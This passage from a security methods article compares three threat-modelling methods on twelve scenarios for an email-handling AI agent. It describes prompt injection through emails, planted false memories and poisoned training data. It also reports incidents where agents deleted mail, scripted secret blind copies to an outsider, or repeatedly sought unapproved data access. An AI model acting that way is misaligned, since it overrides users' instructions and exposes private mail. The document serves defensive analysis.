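2. Freeze the versions. STRIDE here means STRIDE per element with the 15 trees that Shostack (2014), in *Threat Trees*, built on the 2006 ones. MAESTRO means the seven-layer version of February 2025.
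3. Ask someone without a stake in any of the methods to pick the scenarios before anyone scores them. The descriptions should avoid the methods' own vocabulary. When Aviv and colleagues prepared the input for STRIDE-GPT, they also removed the catalogue's examples, its attack mechanisms and the expected number of threats.
4. Equalise time and knowledge. Under the fair-baseline rule, STRIDE's added catalogue should be the list that MAESTRO supplies, so here it is Huang's 50 threats for the seven layers. The second and third candidates then differ only in procedure.
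5. Score each scenario as elicited (a specific prompt and a fact about the system lead to it), expressible (it only fits a category or layer) or missed.
6. Have a second person score everything separately, quoting the prompt behind each mark.
7. Report the disagreements, with the totals under each person's marks, before the two scorers discuss them.

Freezing matters because both methods are changing. The Cloud Security Alliance has since released a ten-layer version of MAESTRO, and a new edition of Shostack's book, subtitled "Designing for Security in an AI World", is due in January 2027. STRIDE's table of elements also has variants. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* adds repudiation for data stores, which would give the email agent 63 cells instead of 61. The marks below use the 61-cell version.

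The scoring rule also needs a strict definition of a prompt. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* applies three categories to every data flow, so if the category name alone counted, STRIDE would get credit for prompting almost any attack on a flow. Shostack's trees raise a similar problem because each one ends in a node called "other", which he admits makes it "technically complete". That node doesn't count as a prompt here, and neither does a scenario fitting somewhere in MAESTRO's layers.

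### The twelve scenarios

The first four scenarios are conventional threats of the kind STRIDE was designed for. The next four come from AI catalogues other than MAESTRO's. Three are from OWASP's list for agents, and one, poisoned training data, is from NIST's taxonomy. These sources aren't fully independent of MAESTRO, since Huang has also contributed to OWASP's list for language-model applications.

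One of the OWASP threats, a false note planted in memory, already has a working demonstration. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a tool that writes a single email to make an agent save a false "fact" without mentioning it, then act on it in a later session. The full attack worked in 87.5% of background runs against OpenClaw on GPT-5.4. Those tests started with the email already in the inbox, so they don't measure how often the email would get past a spam filter.

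The last four scenarios adapt reported incidents to the email agent:

- Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and then wait. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's context, and the instruction to wait disappeared. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent then binned or archived hundreds of messages. The email agent has no delete function, so in scenario 9 it sends a batch of emails instead.
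- In October 2026, an OpenAI research model was writing a document about health and fitness when the software condensed its context. It then prepared scripts to blind-copy outgoing mail to an outside address. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, reports that the scripts never ran, and that the condensed summary had described the task correctly.
- Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes real phishing emails with hidden text for AI assistants. The text could make an assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent, so that the user opens it.
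- Two Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to reach company data without approval, including email. One had just promised an employee that it would stop offering regular check-ins. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that a gateway blocked every attempt, and that a background feature, switched on by default, had caused them.

All the frozen versions predate these incidents, so none of them can contain lessons from one.

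### The marks

The marks below are the author's own illustration. One person chose the scenarios and scored them, which breaks steps 3 and 6 of the protocol. The marks assume that a competent analyst who is new to AI completes every step. Words in quotation marks name tree nodes or list entries. A question mark means that a second scorer could reasonably change the mark.

| Scenario | STRIDE | STRIDE plus MAESTRO's lists | MAESTRO |
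|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A stranger writes as the user's manager | Elicited: spoofing tree, "no authentication" | Elicited, as in STRIDE | Expressible: layer 7 |
| 2. A genuine invoice arrives twice and the agent forwards it twice for payment | Elicited: tree for tampering with a flow, "replay" | Elicited, as in STRIDE | Expressible: layer 2 |
| 3. A flood of long messages stalls the agent | Elicited: denial-of-service tree, "consume application resource" | Elicited, as in STRIDE | Elicited: layer 4, "denial of service" |
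| 4. The user denies sending an email | Elicited: repudiation tree, "deny sending" | Elicited, as in STRIDE | Elicited: layer 7, "repudiation" |
| 5. A stranger's email tells the agent to forward a contract | Expressible?: elevation of privilege | Elicited, as in MAESTRO | Elicited: layer 1, "adversarial examples", and layer 7, "agent tool misuse" |
| 6. A stranger's email plants a false note in memory | Elicited?: tree for tampering with a store, "use another program to write" | Elicited, as in MAESTRO | Elicited: layer 2, "data tampering" |
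| 7. Someone has poisoned the model's training data | Missed: not on the diagram | Elicited, as in MAESTRO | Elicited: layer 1, "data poisoning" |
| 8. Dozens of harmless approval requests wear the user down before a harmful one | Expressible?: elevation of privilege | Expressible?, as in STRIDE | Expressible: layer 7 |
| 9. The agent loses the instruction to wait and sends a batch of emails | Expressible: tampering | Expressible, as in STRIDE | Expressible: layer 3 |
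| 10. The agent starts blind-copying mail to an outsider, with no attacker involved | Expressible: information disclosure | Expressible, as in STRIDE | Expressible: layer 1 |
| 11. Hidden text makes the agent's summary call a phishing email urgent | Expressible: tampering | Elicited, as in MAESTRO | Elicited: layer 1, "adversarial examples" |
| 12. The agent reads the mailbox overnight after the user told it not to | Expressible: elevation of privilege | Expressible, as in STRIDE | Elicited?: step 3, "privilege escalation" across layers |
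| **Elicited** | **5** | **8** | **7** |

MAESTRO's lists help with scenario 5 even though they don't name prompt injection. Unlike STRIDE, they include the fact that specially crafted inputs can make a model behave unexpectedly. An analyst who combines this with the entry on tool misuse at flow 5 has enough information to find the attack.

### Where a second scorer might disagree

The most interesting dispute is over scenario 6. Shostack's 2014 tree for tampering with a data store includes the case where an attacker who can't write to the store gets another program to do it, which describes memory poisoning well. The analyst knows that the agent saves notes about what it reads in emails, so she could find the threat without knowing anything about AI. A stricter scorer might object that an email like MemGhost's also has to instruct the agent, and an analyst new to AI wouldn't know that an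 email can do that.

The same objection explains the mark for scenario 5. Another node, "use other consumers", prompts the analyst to consider whether the attacker could find a program that will read the data for him. The email agent is such a program, but neither the tree nor the diagram shows that a language model may obey a message it reads. A generous scorer would still call the threat elicited, because the node brings the analyst so close to identifying it.

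For scenario 8, the elevation-of-privilege tree includes a warning that people are less likely to use an authorisation system well if it is hard to use. From this, the analyst might think of a user who clicks "approve" without looking, though perhaps not of an attacker who deliberately causes the careless approval. For scenario 12, Huang's entry covers "an agent or attacker" gaining unauthorised privileges, so it can apply without an attacker. But the agent already had access to the mailbox and lacked only permission to use it at that moment.

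| Scorer | STRIDE | STRIDE plus lists | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict on every disputed mark | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| As marked above | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Generous on every disputed mark | 7 | 9 | 7 |

STRIDE plus the lists comes first in every row. The order of the other two is much less certain, because a scorer who was generous to STRIDE and strict with MAESTRO would put STRIDE ahead by 7 to 6.

### How little the totals prove

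A *sign test* checks whether one method's lead over another could be luck. It uses only the scenarios in which one method elicits the threat and the other doesn't. If the methods were equally good, each of these scenarios would be equally likely to favour either one. If all *n* of them favour the same method, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5^n.

| Comparison | Scenarios favouring each | p-value |
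|---|---|---|
| STRIDE plus lists against STRIDE | 3 to 0 | 0.25 |
| MAESTRO against STRIDE | 4 to 2 | 0.69 |
| STRIDE plus lists against MAESTRO | 2 to 1 | 1.00 |

None of these is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Under the strict reading of scenario 6, four scenarios would separate STRIDE from STRIDE plus the lists, all in favour of the lists, but the p-value would still be 0.125. Five such scenarios would give 0.063. Getting below the threshold would take at least six, which would give 0.031.

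The first comparison is also biased, because STRIDE plus the lists contains every step of STRIDE and so, on paper, can never elicit fewer threats. Twenty scenarios in its favour would produce a tiny p-value without showing that the lists were worth the time they take.

The other two comparisons could favour either side, but the test still wrongly assumes that the scenarios are independent and a random sample of the threats the agent will face. Scenarios 5 and 11 both depend on a model following instructions in a stranger's text, so a list that helps with one will probably help with the other. Scenarios 9 and 10 both come from incidents that happened after an agent's context was condensed.

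Nobody has a list of the threats that agents actually face and how often each occurs, so we can't draw a random sample. Shostack wrote in 2014 that the security community knew relatively little about which threats occur in practice. Published incidents don't supply this information either. For example, Barracuda, the security company that analysed the phishing emails, did not say how widespread the campaign was.

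Changing one scenario can change the result. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports a demonstration in which researchers passed instructions between two accounts' agents through a shared software service. One agent then handed over its user's Gmail data. STRIDE would miss this threat because the email agent's diagram has no such service. The other two candidates would have a good chance of finding it through MAESTRO's "lateral movement" entry for layer 4. If this scenario replaced the repeated invoice, STRIDE plus the lists and MAESTRO would tie at 8. If the team had drawn the service as a data store, they would probably have found the threat with STRIDE too, through its "weak permissions" node.

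### Changing the weights

The total weights the three groups of scenarios equally. A team that has had trouble with unprompted behaviour might care more about the incidents, while one that handles many invoices might care more about conventional fraud. The table shows what happens if one group counts three times as much as each of the others, which makes the maximum score 20.

| Weighting | STRIDE | STRIDE plus lists | MAESTRO |
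|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, out of 12 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Conventional threats count triple | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| AI catalogue threats count triple | 7 | 14 | 13 |
| Incidents count triple | 5 | 10 | 11 |

The ranking changes with the weights. MAESTRO falls to last if conventional threats count triple, ties with STRIDE plus the lists if incidents count double, and ranks first if incidents count triple. But its first place depends on the disputed mark for scenario 12. If that mark were changed to "expressible", STRIDE plus the lists would do at least as well as MAESTRO in every group, so no choice of weights could put MAESTRO ahead.

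The team should agree on the weights before anyone sees the marks, because someone who preferred MAESTRO and knew the marks could find a respectable reason to give recent incidents more weight.

### Choosing a method

For the email agent, STRIDE plus MAESTRO's lists is the sensible choice. The team can read the list entries and see that they include threats it would have missed by working from its own diagram, and it can keep the STRIDE prompts that reveal the forged email and the repeated invoice. The p-values add almost nothing to this decision. Huang himself calls STRIDE a good starting point that needs AI-specific additions.

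The misses are more useful than the totals, because they show what to add:

- Huang's five kinds of cross-layer threat take up only a few lines, and a STRIDE analyst can go through them once at the end. They might catch scenario 12.
- OWASP's entry on overwhelmed reviewers covers scenario 8.
- The team should draw the model's context as a data store. Shostack's tree for tampering with a store includes "wraparound", in which a full store deletes its oldest data to make room. That is close to what happened to Yue's instruction, but the email agent's diagram shows the context only as a flow, so the analyst never reaches that node.
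- For each action the agent can take, the analyst should ask STPA's question about when it would be unsafe. This covers scenarios 9, 10 and 12 without needing an attacker.

With these additions, the method would probably elicit all 12 scenarios, but that score would be meaningless because the team would have written the additions after seeing those scenarios. To check whether the additions help with other scenarios, the person who picked the set should hold a few back until the team has finished revising the method.

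The main argument against this choice is that it takes longer. Suppose a STRIDE cell takes five minutes, a list entry three, and each of the 21 pairs of layers in MAESTRO five. STRIDE then takes about 5 hours, STRIDE plus the lists 7.6, and MAESTRO 4.3. These timings are guesses, but with a five-hour limit, the analyst using STRIDE plus the lists would get only two-thirds of the way through, and MAESTRO might well be the better choice. Without that limit, an extra three hours is justified for a single agent that can send a company's private mail to anyone.

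A full trial would take too much time to be worthwhile for one agent. It would need about 25 pairs of analysts for each method to detect a difference of 0.20 in coverage, assuming the variation between teams that Scandariato and colleagues found. At four hours each, those 100 people would spend 400 hours, not counting training and scoring. MAESTRO would save about 3.3 hours per review compared with STRIDE plus the lists, so if the trial showed that the company could safely switch, it would recover those 400 hours after roughly 120 reviews. A bank that reviews hundreds of agents a year might find that worthwhile.

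A much smaller test, taking about half an hour, could settle one of the disputed marks. The team could give a colleague who is new to AI the diagram and Shostack's tree for tampering with a data store, and ask for threats to the agent's memory. If the colleague comes up with the false note, the tree can elicit it. If not, the team learns less, because another beginner might have succeeded, but it has a good reason to add a more explicit question.

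### Wording the result

Published claims about methods are often stronger than the evidence behind them. Zambare and colleagues write in their abstract that they used MAESTRO to "expose, evaluate, and eliminate vulnerabilities", but they did not test whether their defences stopped the attacks. Bishop Fox more carefully says that MAESTRO "works well in this example", which limits the claim to one flight-booking agent, but does not say how other methods compare.

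For the email agent, a sentence that claims no more than the analysis supports would be:

> "One scorer, using only the written steps, judged that STRIDE with MAESTRO's threat lists elicits 8 of 12 hand-picked scenarios on our email agent, compared with 7 for MAESTRO and 5 for plain STRIDE. A different choice of scenarios could reverse the order of the top two."

An overclaim based on the same table would be:

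> "STRIDE with an AI catalogue finds 60% more threats than STRIDE and outperforms MAESTRO on agentic AI."

The arithmetic is correct, since 8 is 60% more than 5. But "finds" suggests that analysts used the methods, the percentage suggests a rate that would hold for other threats, and "agentic AI" extends the result from one small email agent to a whole field. The claim about MAESTRO is based on a lead of one scenario. While teaching STRIDE, Hernan and colleagues warned readers that anyone who calls his own method the only right one "is mistaken".
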